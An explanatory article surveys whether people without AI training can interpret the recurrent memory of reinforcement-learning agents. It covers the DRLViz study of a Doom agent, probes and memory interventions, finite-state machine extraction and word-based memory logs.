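# Whether non-expert users can interpret the internal memory of trained AI agents

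## What an agent's internal memory is and what it means to read it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the program's settings to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. A chess program receives the whole board, so it can choose a move from the current position alone. An agent controlling a robot in a building or a character in a first-person video game receives only a partial view, so it usually carries a memory from one moment to the next. This memory is a list of unlabelled numbers, and it is an open question whether people without training in AI can tell what the list holds and how the agent uses it.

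### Why a limited view calls for memory

A task in the 1990s game Doom shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *DRLViz*, a paper about a memory display for specialists, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) trained an agent to collect four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. The items, the walls and the agent start each episode, or complete attempt, in random positions. The agent earns 0.5 points for each item it collects in order. If it collects one out of order, it loses 0.25 points and the episode ends. Episodes last at most 525 steps.

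The agent sees only the 90 degrees straight ahead. If it passes the red armour while still looking for the green one, it has to come back later, when its view may show only a wall. It also has to remember which items it has already collected. Researchers call this partial observability. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) states formally that a single observation does not contain enough information to choose well, so the agent has to use the whole sequence of past observations and actions, which a memory compactly summarises.

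A simpler remedy for short gaps is to give the agent several consecutive images at once, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) describes. This helps because one still image does not show how fast anything is moving. But an item that left the view a hundred steps ago appears in none of those images. For gaps of that length, the usual tool is a recurrent network, a neural network that combines each new input with its previous memory state.

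### One step of a recurrent agent

Each step of the agent in Jaunet and colleagues' work begins with a colour image of 112 by 64 pixels. Several layers of the network scan it for visual patterns and reduce it to a shorter list of numbers, the features f_t, where t is the number of the step. Up to this point nothing from the past has entered the calculation. The recurrent part of the network then combines the features with the memory state from the step before:

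h_t = Ψ(h_{t-1}, f_t)

Here h_{t-1} is the old memory state, h_t is the new one, and Ψ is a function learned during training. This agent's memory state is 128 numbers, each between -1 and 1. A final layer converts these into probabilities for five movements (forward, left, right, and forward with a turn to either side), and the trained agent takes the most probable one. The movement changes the view, and the next step starts with h_t as the old memory. The past can influence the agent's choice only through those 128 numbers.

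The function Ψ is of a type called a gated recurrent unit, and its inner arithmetic explains how an element can hold one value for a long time and then switch. For each element, as Wang and colleagues set out, the unit calculates a candidate value c_t from the features and the old memory, and a gate value z_t between 0 and 1. It then mixes old and new:

h_t = (1 - z_t) × h_{t-1} + z_t × c_t

When the gate is near 0, the old value survives almost untouched. When it is near 1, the candidate takes over.

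This arithmetic doesn't give any element a meaning. Wang and colleagues froze the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the rest. Across a wide range of tasks, these agents performed as well as agents with fully trained memories, with modest losses in a few cases. The layers after the memory can learn to extract useful information from a random mixture, so good play is weak evidence that each memory element stands for something a person has a word for.

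A grid can show a whole episode at once. Each column is the memory state at one time step, and each row, read from left to right, is the history of one memory element. A full-length episode gives 128 × 525, or 67,200, numbers. Jaunet and colleagues colour negative values blue, positive values orange and values near zero grey. The order of the rows is arbitrary, so neighbouring rows may be unrelated. A reader looks for rows that change when something happens in the game.

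### An invented example

The following episode and its numbers are invented. The agent already has the green armour and is looking for the red one.

| Step | Event in the game | Element 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only a wall in view | -0.9 |
| 41 | Red armour comes into view round a corner | -0.8 |
| 42 | Red armour closer | -0.3 |
| 43 | Agent collects the red armour | +0.6 |
| 44 | Only a wall in view | +0.9 |
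| 45 to the end | Search for the other items | about +0.9 |

At step 43, the usual gate update makes the value jump from -0.3 to +0.6. The gate value is 0.75 and the candidate is +0.9, so the new value is 0.25 × (-0.3) + 0.75 × 0.9 = +0.6.

A reader might conclude that element 17 records whether the agent has seen the red armour, because its value starts to change when the armour appears and stays high after the armour is out of view. Another reader might conclude that it records whether the agent has collected the armour, because the value turns positive at the pick-up and stays positive. Both readings fit every row of the table, and studying this episode further will not decide between them.

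An episode in which the agent sees the red armour before it is allowed to collect it could rule out one of two readings of element 17, "has seen the red armour" or "has collected it". Suppose the agent starts facing the red armour but has not yet found the green armour, so the rules require it to leave the red armour where it is. If element 17 rises to +0.9 and stays there while the red armour is still on the floor, "has collected it" is wrong. If the element stays near -0.9 until the agent picks up the red armour, "has seen it" is wrong, but the element might still record a sighting only once the agent has the green armour. Testing that would take another episode, in which the agent already has the green armour and keeps the red armour in view across a long hall before reaching it.

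Some rival readings fit every episode equally well. Because the order of collection is fixed, "has collected the red armour" and "has collected at least two items" are true at exactly the same steps of every game. Only a game with different rules could distinguish them. A similar problem arises with real agents. One specialist who used DRLViz took an element as a sign that the green armour had come into view, then revised that reading after checking other episodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that several competing explanations can still fit all the available observations even after extensive analysis and experiment.

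### Four things "interpreting" can mean

A person who claims to understand element 17 may mean that they can describe what it holds, predict the agent's behaviour from it, say whether the agent uses it, or notice when their own reading is wrong. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, and researchers test them with different tools.

The standard tool for describing an agent's memory is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a named property from a network's activations (the values the network computes at a given place while it runs). *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent sees the whole board, so its memory is of interest for the plans it may contain rather than for information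 about hidden surroundings. The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A probe given the 32 numbers for one square in one layer predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than a probe given only the picture of the board.

Users can predict what an agent will do without being able to describe what its memory represents. Someone who has noticed that the agent heads for health packs only when element 17 is positive can predict its next move without knowing what the element represents. A correct description may also be useless for prediction, because a network can carry information that no later calculation uses. Barez and colleagues give leftovers from earlier processing as an example, and they include "the model uses this" among the claims that a probe alone cannot support.

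To test whether an agent uses information held in its memory, researchers intervene, which means they change an internal state and observe how the behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and altered the memory to push the agent towards the long one. When they altered the third layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. In the first layer the box intervention worked only 56.2 per cent of the time, even though the probes had read the three layers about equally well. How clearly a layer holds information is therefore a poor guide to how much changing it there will control behaviour. A separate study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), also found that changing the memory's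 record of future box movements changed those movements. If an intervention has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, such as the pixels of a piece of armour. For an agent with memory, the map shows only part of what the agent uses to decide, because the decision also depends on the previous memory state, h_{t-1}. An item behind the agent may still affect the decision through memory, but it has no pixels for the map to mark.

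Noticing a mistaken reading depends less on tools than on deciding in advance what evidence would count against it. In the invented example, that evidence comes from the episode where the agent has to walk away from the red armour. Someone who has seen only the first episode may feel sure of "has seen it" and have no reason to doubt it.

### Who is reading

Studies usually define "non-experts" by what they lack in AI knowledge, so the term covers both experienced Doom players without AI training and people who know neither AI nor the game. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), for example, recruited people without a background in machine-learning research to explore language models. An AI expert, a person who builds or studies machine-learning models, knows that row order is arbitrary and that a row which tracks an event may play no part in the decision. An experienced player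 without that training knows that an agent will often come across the red armour too early and have to leave it, and the deciding episode comes from this knowledge of the game. A poor result from people who know neither field doesn't show how well an experienced player could do.

Every reader forms a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and why. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as a representation that people build through interaction, shaped by their prior knowledge and expectations. They add that researchers study it with methods as different as interviews, drawings and prediction tests, which makes results hard to compare. A mental model can be accurate about behaviour ("it goes for one item at a time") and still contain nothing about memory.

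### Recurrent memory and transformer activations

Much of the recent research on reading internal states concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 16,000 activations, and each further token adds 32 more. The Doom agent's memory, by contrast, holds 128 numbers at every step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the contrast as one of timing, because a transformer retains its whole history and often selects what is relevant only when it needs it, whereas a recurrent network filters information as it arrives.

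In a transformer, the activations for the word "armour" stay in place, so a researcher can go back to them. In the Doom agent, whatever remains at step 300 of an armour from step 40 has been through 260 updates and shares its 128 numbers with everything else the agent has retained. Interventions also spread differently, because a change to the memory state feeds into every later update. According to Barez and colleagues, research on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace effects across updates.

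Some recurrent networks are language models, so researchers can test directly whether interpretability methods built for transformers also work on them. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such methods on two families of these models, Mamba and RWKV. Most of the methods worked, though attempts to steer the models had weaker effects on some behaviours. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found a more serious obstacle in Mamba models, which have token-by-token activations much like a transformer's and also a recurrent state that compresses everything before the current token. On arithmetic prompts, a method for recovering a model's intermediate concepts scored 0.460 out of 1 on one model's token-by-token activations and 0.795 on its recurrent state. Applying the method unchanged, to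 the token-by-token activations alone, would therefore have recovered those concepts less well. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), it is still an open question whether the fixed size of a recurrent state also changes which concepts a model learns.

Because a language model produces words, researchers can run its output step early to translate an intermediate state into words the model might have written. The Doom agent can only output five movements, so the same method would return something like "turn right". A person has to think of any richer label, such as "red armour collected", and test it. Studies in which people read a language model's states as words therefore provide little evidence of how well the same people would interpret a grid of unlabelled numbers. In both kinds of model, a state may hold information that the model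 does not use.

Researchers have responded to the difficulty of reading memory in three ways. The first leaves the reading to specialists and gives them better tools, such as DRLViz. The second translates memory into a readout, which is something a person can read, such as a word, a label or a colour. The third explains the agent's behaviour and goals without reading its memory. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) took this third approach in a study with 70 online participants who were not AI experts.

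## The case that reading memory is work for specialists

Before DRLViz, specialists examined a trained agent's memory largely by hand. Jaunet and colleagues met three of them twelve times over seven months while designing the tool, and watched how they worked. The specialists recorded videos of the agent's episodes, printed its internal values as it ran (sometimes only for moments when an item was in view) and searched the printouts for unusual numbers. DRLViz speeds this up, but users still have to decide where to look and what a pattern means. Three researchers' experience with the tool is a natural source of evidence that this takes training.

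### What the tool displays

The main view in DRLViz is the memory grid. Its rows come in arbitrary order, so a user first has to group the interesting ones. The tool can sort the rows by four scores, over a whole episode or a selected interval.

The table below applies each score to steps 40 to 44 of the invented example, where element 17 has the values -0.9, -0.8, -0.3, +0.6 and +0.9. The last column scores a second invented element that stays at +0.9. Here h_{t,i} is the value of element i at step t, "abs" means dropping any minus sign, and the selected interval is steps 43 and 44.

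| Score | Formula | Element 17 | Constant element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | sum over t of abs(h_{t,i}) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Change | sum over t of abs(h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Stable | 1 / change | 0.56 | infinite |
| Similar | abs(average over all steps - average over the selected interval) | 0.85 | 0 |

The rows a user sees first depend on the score used to sort them. Jaunet and colleagues describe activation as a guide to the elements most involved in decisions, because modern training methods make high values in an unused element very unlikely. Yet the constant element has a higher activation score than element 17, even though its value is the same whether the agent faces a wall or armour. Sorting by change ranks element 17 higher. The name "similar" doesn't help users understand that score, which is high for elements whose average during the interval differs from their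 average over the episode.

Timelines below the grid show facts taken from the simulator, such as the agent's health, when it collects an item, and whether an item is in view and at what angle. A user can drag one of these timelines over the grid and look for an element that changes at the same moments. Another timeline shows how much the agent's direction varies over three consecutive steps. High variation suggests hesitation, but an agent stuck against a wall may score low because its movements no longer change its direction.

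Another timeline shows "decision ambiguity", defined as 1 - V, where V is the variance of the probabilities the agent gives to its possible movements. The published scale runs from 0 for "sure" to 1 for "unsure". If all five movements have a probability of 0.2, V is 0 and the ambiguity is 1. If one movement has a probability of 1, V is only 0.16, so the ambiguity is still 0.84. Unless the software rescales the figure, a user who took 0.84 for serious doubt would be wrong, because the agent is certain of its movement.

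The remaining view is a two-dimensional projection that shows each memory state as a dot, using a method called t-SNE to place similar states close together. When a user draws a loop around a cluster of dots, the grid shows only the steps at which those states occurred. DRLViz can also use a one-dimensional version of t-SNE to reorder the rows.

### What three researchers made of it

Jaunet and colleagues evaluated the tool with three researchers from two laboratories, all experienced in building deep reinforcement learning models (agents that learn with many-layered neural networks). Each watched a 10-minute demonstration on a simpler Doom task, then had about 35 minutes to explore recordings of the item-collecting agent while thinking aloud. A questionnaire and a discussion followed. The study recorded the experts' conclusions but had no correct answers to check them against, so it could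 not measure how often they were right.

Expert 1 had designed both the agent's model and its task, and he was the main collaborator in building DRLViz. He selected the stretch between the agent collecting the health pack and collecting the blue sphere, then sorted the rows by change. Two elements stood out because they were blue during that stretch and grey for the rest of the episode. He called them flags, meaning elements that record a yes or a no, and suggested that they represented "has the health pack, so now needs the sphere". But on closer inspection, both were already active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack. A simple record of collecting an item should not switch on beforehand, so his label needs at least some adjustment.

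He also noticed the agent turning right for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end, and found that it had entered the same dead end twice. He concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. The behaviour can't establish this, because the agent may have had the information in memory and not used it.

Expert 2 sorted the memory elements by stability and found one that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. He read it as "has seen the health pack", but that would still be true after the agent collected the pack, so "has seen it and still needs it" better fits the element switching off. In another episode, the blue sphere came into view too early. The saliency map did not mark it, and the memory showed no visible change. When the sphere reappeared after the agent had collected the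 other three items, the map marked it and the memory visibly changed. Expert 2 first thought the agent had not perceived the sphere the first time, then concluded that it had intentionally ignored the sphere, but the display is compatible with either explanation.

Expert 3 was the most instructive because he tested his own reading. He first found a cluster in the projection that covered the steps from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view. He then sorted those steps by stability, which led him to a single element, and followed that element into other episodes.

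| What he saw | The element | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Red armour in view at the start, green armour later | Blue until the green armour appears, then orange | It records whether the agent has seen the green armour |
| No armour in view at the start | Grey at the start | The first reading does not explain the grey |
| Green armour in view from the start | Orange throughout | It records whether the agent has seen an armour of either kind |
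| Green armour collected, red armour still in view | Stays orange | It also records that the agent has collected the green armour |

His final reading gives the element two roles. A simpler reading would also fit all four rows: the element is grey when the agent has seen no armour, blue when it has seen only the red armour, and orange once it has seen the green armour. DRLViz shows positive and negative values in separate colours because they may represent different things in the model, and this element may be an example. More episodes could distinguish the two readings, for example one in which the agent has seen the green armour but not yet collected it when the red armour comes into view.

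The four observations show why an expert can establish so little with certainty in an hour. An experienced researcher needed several episodes to get past a wrong label for one element out of 128, in an agent whose task has only four items, and his last label is still open to doubt. All three experts agreed that the agent's general strategy is to pursue one item at a time, but that is also the conclusion a person could most easily have reached by watching the replays without the grid.

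Parts of the tool confused even the experts. Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first", though he soon got used to it, and Experts 1 and 2 called it easy to use. All three rated the two-dimensional projection the most useful view, but they found the zoom on the memory unintuitive because it made them lose sight of the rows they wanted to follow. Expert 2 struggled to understand how the sorting options worked, especially the one-dimensional projection. Expert 3 did not fully see how the projection-based sorting helped, and proposed sorting rows by an event in the game instead, such as an item coming into view.

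The experts also said their findings were hard to communicate to others. Jaunet and colleagues suggest using charts, similar to finite-state machines, in which each box stands for a local strategy, such as reaching an item. They also acknowledge that DRLViz can neither confirm nor refute the findings, which suggest hypotheses that researchers then have to test by other means, such as statistics.

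### Testing a reading by erasing memory

Memory masking is one way to test a hypothesis outside the display. The researcher multiplies chosen memory elements by 0 while the agent plays, then compares its performance with that of the intact agent. Jaunet and colleagues tried this on a different agent, which had 512 memory elements and an easier task, collecting health packs to survive. They kept the 256 elements with the highest activation scores and erased the rest. Averaged over 100 episodes, the agent survived 493.92 steps with half its memory and 503.98 with all of it, a difference of 2 per cent. With half its memory, it also collected slightly more health packs (37.88 against 37.56) and poison (4.66 against 4.28).

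From this they hypothesize that at least 256 of the elements are not essential. The result shows that this agent can do nearly as well on this task without those particular 256, but not that the activation score picked the right ones, because the comparison includes no agent with a random half of its memory or with only the low-scoring half. The gap of ten steps is also hard to judge without a measure of how much the episodes varied. And the erased elements may have held useful information that the remaining ones duplicated.

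Setting an element to 0 can also add false information to the memory instead of removing information. In Expert 3's element, for example, a value near zero occurred when the agent had not yet seen any armour. The gain for a human reader is modest in any case, since 256 elements over some 500 steps still make about 128,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as in the grid that the three experts faced.

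More recent work uses finer interventions. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), researchers took the memory state that an agent had settled into once it had solved its task, and gave it to the agent at the start of a new episode. The agent then typically settled into successful behaviour in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 from a cold start. When the researchers scrambled only the directions that a statistical analysis had ranked highest, the agent again needed about 250 steps. Each of these directions mixes many elements, so no single row of a grid corresponds to it. *MemJev* (2026) describes a cruder swap, in which an agent received, before each decision, the memory of a different episode of the same task. Its success rate dropped to 36.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the agent relies on what its memory holds about the current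 episode, but it does not indicate what any element means.

Even a well-run test can mislead someone who does not know the method. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones that temporarily lose control to an override and then get it back. The researchers used probes to measure how much the agent's memory still held about its flight, with a score of 1 for perfect recovery and roughly 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. After an interruption, the agent may keep the information in a different form, which a probe trained on uninterrupted flights cannot read. A person who saw only that probe's lower score could easily conclude that the drone had forgotten where it was going. The study therefore also trains a separate probe for each condition.

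Erasing memory is nevertheless the one technique of this group that its inventors opened to the public. *What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is an interactive web article about a Doom agent with a smaller memory of 32 elements. The article first explains how the agent works, then lets readers erase elements and see how the agent moves without them, with no need to retrain the model. This suits a lay reader better than the grid does, because the result appears as a path through a maze, and an agent that runs in circles is easy to recognise. Working out why it does so is harder, since the erased element might have recorded a location, a collected item or a recent turn. Neither the article nor the DRLViz paper reports any test of what readers learned from it.

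To examine a different agent with the public code from Jaunet and colleagues, a user needs a local server and a data file that lists the agent's image, position, action probabilities and memory values at every step. A separate script produces the reduced memories. Creating the data file requires running the agent and recording its internals, so in practice the person who creates it must be one of the agent's developers or someone they have given access to.

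### Other tools, other networks

Specialist tools for other recurrent networks support the case because their designers faced similar obstacles and mostly chose the same audience. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) covers networks that process sequences such as text, musical chords and DNA. The team abandoned an early prototype that used a coloured grid, because such a grid becomes unwieldy as the number of elements grows, colour conveys exact values poorly, and the layout gives prominence to the arbitrary order of the rows. LSTMVis instead draws each element as a line. The user marks a phrase, and the tool finds the elements that stay above a chosen threshold throughout it, then searches a large collection of text for other passages with a similar pattern.

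Strobelt and colleagues found that single elements rarely had a clear meaning in text and biological data, except for some that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a network trained on pop and rock songs, one element could switch on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when the progression resolved. How readable a memory is therefore depends partly on how regular the task is. The Doom task is very regular, with four items in a fixed order, so people using DRLViz may have had a memory that was easy to read.

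A recurrent network that processes text also spreads information across many memory elements. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) report that almost every memory element changes with each word, and that a single element may respond strongly to a whole set of words. They infer that displaying the raw values cannot explain what each element does. Their tool, RNNVis, calculates how much each word changes each element on average, and groups related elements and words. It is meant for people who build such networks, and the two specialists who guided its design are also co-authors of the paper.

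*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the analysis of agents' internal dynamics uniquely challenging. An analyst can give a language network any sentence, but must test an agent on coherent sequences of events that it could really go through, chosen to cover enough situations. The paper also describes the available tools, which came from language research, as ill-suited to connecting an agent's surroundings, memory and behaviour.

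Two tools address that connection directly. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for studying an agent that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre and has a memory of 256 elements. The developers train the agent in simulation and then move it to a real robot arm, where the friction is different and unknown. The layers that locate the ball still work well after the move, but the memory layer works poorly, which gives experts a practical reason to examine it. They can select a pattern in the memory and search hundreds of test runs for the same pattern, to see whether the ball moves in the same way each time. This goes some way beyond Expert 3's manual checking of one episode at a time, but it tests only whether the pattern and the movement occur together, not whether the pattern causes the movement. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement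 Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for agents that play Atari video games. It ranks memory elements by several measures and lets users alter the agent's input to see how the network responds. The researchers evaluated it with deep learning experts.

RNNbow, which the DRLViz paper describes as a tool for non-experts, is only an apparent exception, because it displays gradients rather than memory. Training uses gradients to decide how much to adjust each setting of a network after an error. *RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The man bought a toy for his dog". To learn that "his" depends on "man", the network has to carry the correction for a mistake at "his" back five words. RNNbow draws coloured bars that show how quickly such corrections fade, averaged over all memory elements. A user can see whether the network can learn long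 connections, but not what it remembers in a given sentence.

The non-experts in Cashman and colleagues' paper are people who tune simple one-layer networks, perhaps as students, and have to choose the size of the memory and the type of recurrent unit, rather than members of the general public. Cashman and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network that learns to write computer code, and report no study with users. They justify dividing the audience by arguing that anyone who understands how the settings of a large network interact can probably write their own analysis scripts, and may find a visual tool superfluous. If so, the people who most need a visual tool are also the least prepared to interpret what it shows.

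### The comparison nobody has made

Jaunet and colleagues chose experts as the users of DRLViz. They did not test lay people or claim that lay people would fail. Later papers are sometimes imprecise about this. *AutoDOViz* (2023) lists DRLViz among several visual tools and says they all point out how difficult such agents are for non-experts to interpret, but the DRLViz paper does not say this. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) are more exact in *Why?*, where they describe DRLViz and similar tools as aids for experts who debug a model from the inside. They built their own tool, intended for non-experts, around the agent's outward behaviour.

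There is little sign that the designers of the expert tools tested them on non-experts. LSTMVis comes closest, because its designers put it online for everybody. They divide users into architects, who design networks; trainers, who apply known designs to their own field; and end users, whom they left for later work. Even their examples of end users are data scientists and product engineers. The website drew about 5,600 visitors in its first week. Over the first 300 days, only 10 per cent of users tried the demonstration, and most of those stayed with the examples from the introductory video. One secondary-school pupil wrote that they were using the tool to learn about recurrent networks. The traffic figures measure interest in the tool, but they don't show whether anyone read a memory correctly.

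There is no known controlled study in which people without AI training try to interpret the raw memory of a recurrent agent, with or without a tool like DRLViz. The case for leaving the task to specialists therefore rests on how hard they find it themselves, and on the technical access and knowledge that a proper test requires. These are good reasons to expect an untrained person to do badly alone with the grid, but weaker reasons to exclude that person from the work altogether. Expert 3 needed his training to find the right row among 128, but he corrected his label by replaying episodes and noticing which armour was in view, which an experienced Doom player could have done.

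## The case for translating memory into words, states and labels

Knowing Doom well helps a player little in reading an agent's memory when it is shown as a grid of 128 coloured rows. The obstacle may therefore be the raw form of the memory rather than the subject. If so, researchers should translate memory into something familiar before asking anyone to read it. They have tried diagrams with a few states, written words, and labelled gauges beside a chat window.

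### Diagrams with a few states

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked; a coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. As *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a recurrent network running on a computer is already a finite-state machine, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. But nobody could draw the machine for a network whose memory holds 128 numbers, because those numbers have too many possible combinations.

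Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to extract a machine small enough to draw:

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes and record its features and memory states.
2. Train two small networks, one on the features and one on the memory states. Each converts a list of numbers into a code, in which every position is -1, 0 or +1, and then rebuilds the list from the code.
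3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that everything it sees and remembers passes through the codes. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original agent's action probabilities.
4. Let the altered agent play. Treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation, and record in a table which state follows from each pair.
5. Merge states wherever this cannot change any later action.

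In symbols, step 2 is b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))). The encoder E turns the list x into values between -1 and 1, "quantize" rounds them to -1, 0 or +1, and the decoder D rebuilds the list. If the encoder produces 0.8, -0.1 and -0.7, the code is +1, 0, -1. The code can be longer than the memory. Koul and colleagues' Atari agents had 32 memory elements and codes of 64 or 128 positions, so the simplification comes from the rounding. A code of 64 positions has more than 10^30 possible forms, but the Pong agent used fewer than 400 of them.

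The table shows one extracted machine for each of four games.

| Game | Original agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine has one state for each of the agent's three actions. Each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine responds to the current screen without using memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation, so it goes through a fixed series of actions whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching the agent play.

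Anyone could understand these two conclusions, but it took specialists to draw them. The diagrams are harder to read than their size suggests, because each state is labeled with an action, such as moving the paddle, and the observations are codes without names. To learn what a state means, a person still has to check when it occurs in the game. The experts who used DRLViz did much the same with single elements, but they had 128 elements to examine rather than 3 or 8 states. Koul and colleagues had not yet tried to fully analyze what the states and observations mean in any Atari game, and they did not test the diagrams on human readers.

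Another drawback is that the Breakout machine plays worse than the original agent, so anyone who studies its diagram is studying a weaker player. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The machine never presses it, because its codes reproduce such rare moments poorly, and the game runs out of time.

### What merging hides

Two of these three researchers later objected to step 5. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that merging preserves the agent's actions but ignores what the states mean to a person. In one merged Pong machine, four visibly different moments of the game lead into the same state, so a label such as "waiting for the ball" will not fit all of them.

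Their alternative keeps the unmerged machine and simplifies the drawing. A run of states with no choice in it becomes a single arrow marked with its length. The method also combines multiple arrows between the same two states into one and straightens out loops that the agent passes through only once. An arrow can also replace the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent sees. One Bowling machine had 630 states and 552 observations, but only 5 decision points.

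Danesh and colleagues then tested whether each decision mattered by removing branches one at a time and checking the score. In Bowling, they could remove every choice and the machine still scored 60. Their Pong drawing had a single decision point, which sent the agent into one of three loops. The ball starts each round in a very slightly different place depending on whether the round is odd or even, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. With one routine left, the score stayed at 21. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an even number. A map of the pixels behind the agent's choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the agent was planning its shot.

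The two analyses therefore describe Pong in opposite ways. The merged machine from 2018 represents an agent that can play by reacting to the screen without memory, while the pruned machine from 2021 represents one that can play from memory without looking at the screen. Both score 21, because these versions of the games contain no randomness and a fixed routine always works. A lay reader given only one of the diagrams would get a clear account of how the agent plays and have no reason to suspect that the opposite account exists.

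Randomness makes the diagrams much larger. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the pruned machine still had 1,387 states and 184 decision points. In Atari games with randomness, Danesh and colleagues mostly found large numbers of states that did not recur from one episode to the next.

Danesh and colleagues' clearest machine comes from CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After pruning, the machine has 4 states and 2 decision points. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until velocity and angle trigger another change. A person with no AI training could probably follow this, partly because the inputs already have names. The inputs to an agent that sees only pixels have no such names. Danesh and colleagues intended the method for "RL [reinforcement learning] researchers and advanced practitioners",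 and their case studies do not include lay readers.

Recent work has mostly used these machines instead to prove things about an agent's behaviour. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways of fitting a machine to a recurrent agent so that verification software can check it. (A POMDP is the formal model of a task with a limited view.) One applies an existing algorithm to recordings of what the agent observed and did. Since those recordings leave out the memory, the machine's states need not match anything inside the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* works on the memory itself, either by grouping memory states that lie close together or by pushing the network towards fixed transitions. It comes with executable notebooks for analysing other trained agents. Its proofs apply to the extracted machine and carry over to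 the original network only under additional conditions.

### Memory written in words

In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) built an agent whose memory receives words from the start, so it doesn't need to be translated afterwards. The agent uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. An image and a fitting caption should receive similar lists.

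Before the agent starts, the method collects the tokens that CLIP and a language model have in common. For some environments it places each one in short phrases such as "a screenshot of a ...", and averages the lists that CLIP gives for the phrases. At every step, CLIP converts the agent's current view into a list o, and the method compares o with the list s for each word:

similarity(s, o) = (s · o) / (|s| × |o|)

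The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |s| is the length of s as an arrow. The similarity is 1 when both arrows point the same way. The words with the highest similarity go to Transformer-XL, a language model that keeps a cache of its earlier activations. It returns a list of numbers, h_t, that summarises the words so far. The agent chooses its action from h_t and the current image, which a separate trained network processes. This agent's memory is therefore in a transformer, unlike the Doom agent's.

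A person can check which words entered the memory and when. In one of the test tasks, from a collection called Psychlab, the agent sees a stream of objects and must signal whether it has seen each one before. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps and usually involves up to 50 objects. If the agent makes a mistake, a reader can look up the words that the object received the first time and see, without any knowledge of neural networks, whether another object received the same ones. Paischer and colleagues found such mix-ups, traced most of them to the low resolution of the images, and showed that sharper images could correct them.

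The words are a log of what went into the memory. The agent uses h_t, which is still an unlabelled list of numbers, and so is the output of the network that processes the current image. In the invented Doom episode, if the log showed "armour" at steps 41 to 43, a reader would know that the armour was in view, but not whether the agent's memory records the sighting or the pick-up. Paischer and colleagues also tried using CLIP for the current image, which would have made that part readable too, but that agent performed worse on a test of memory.

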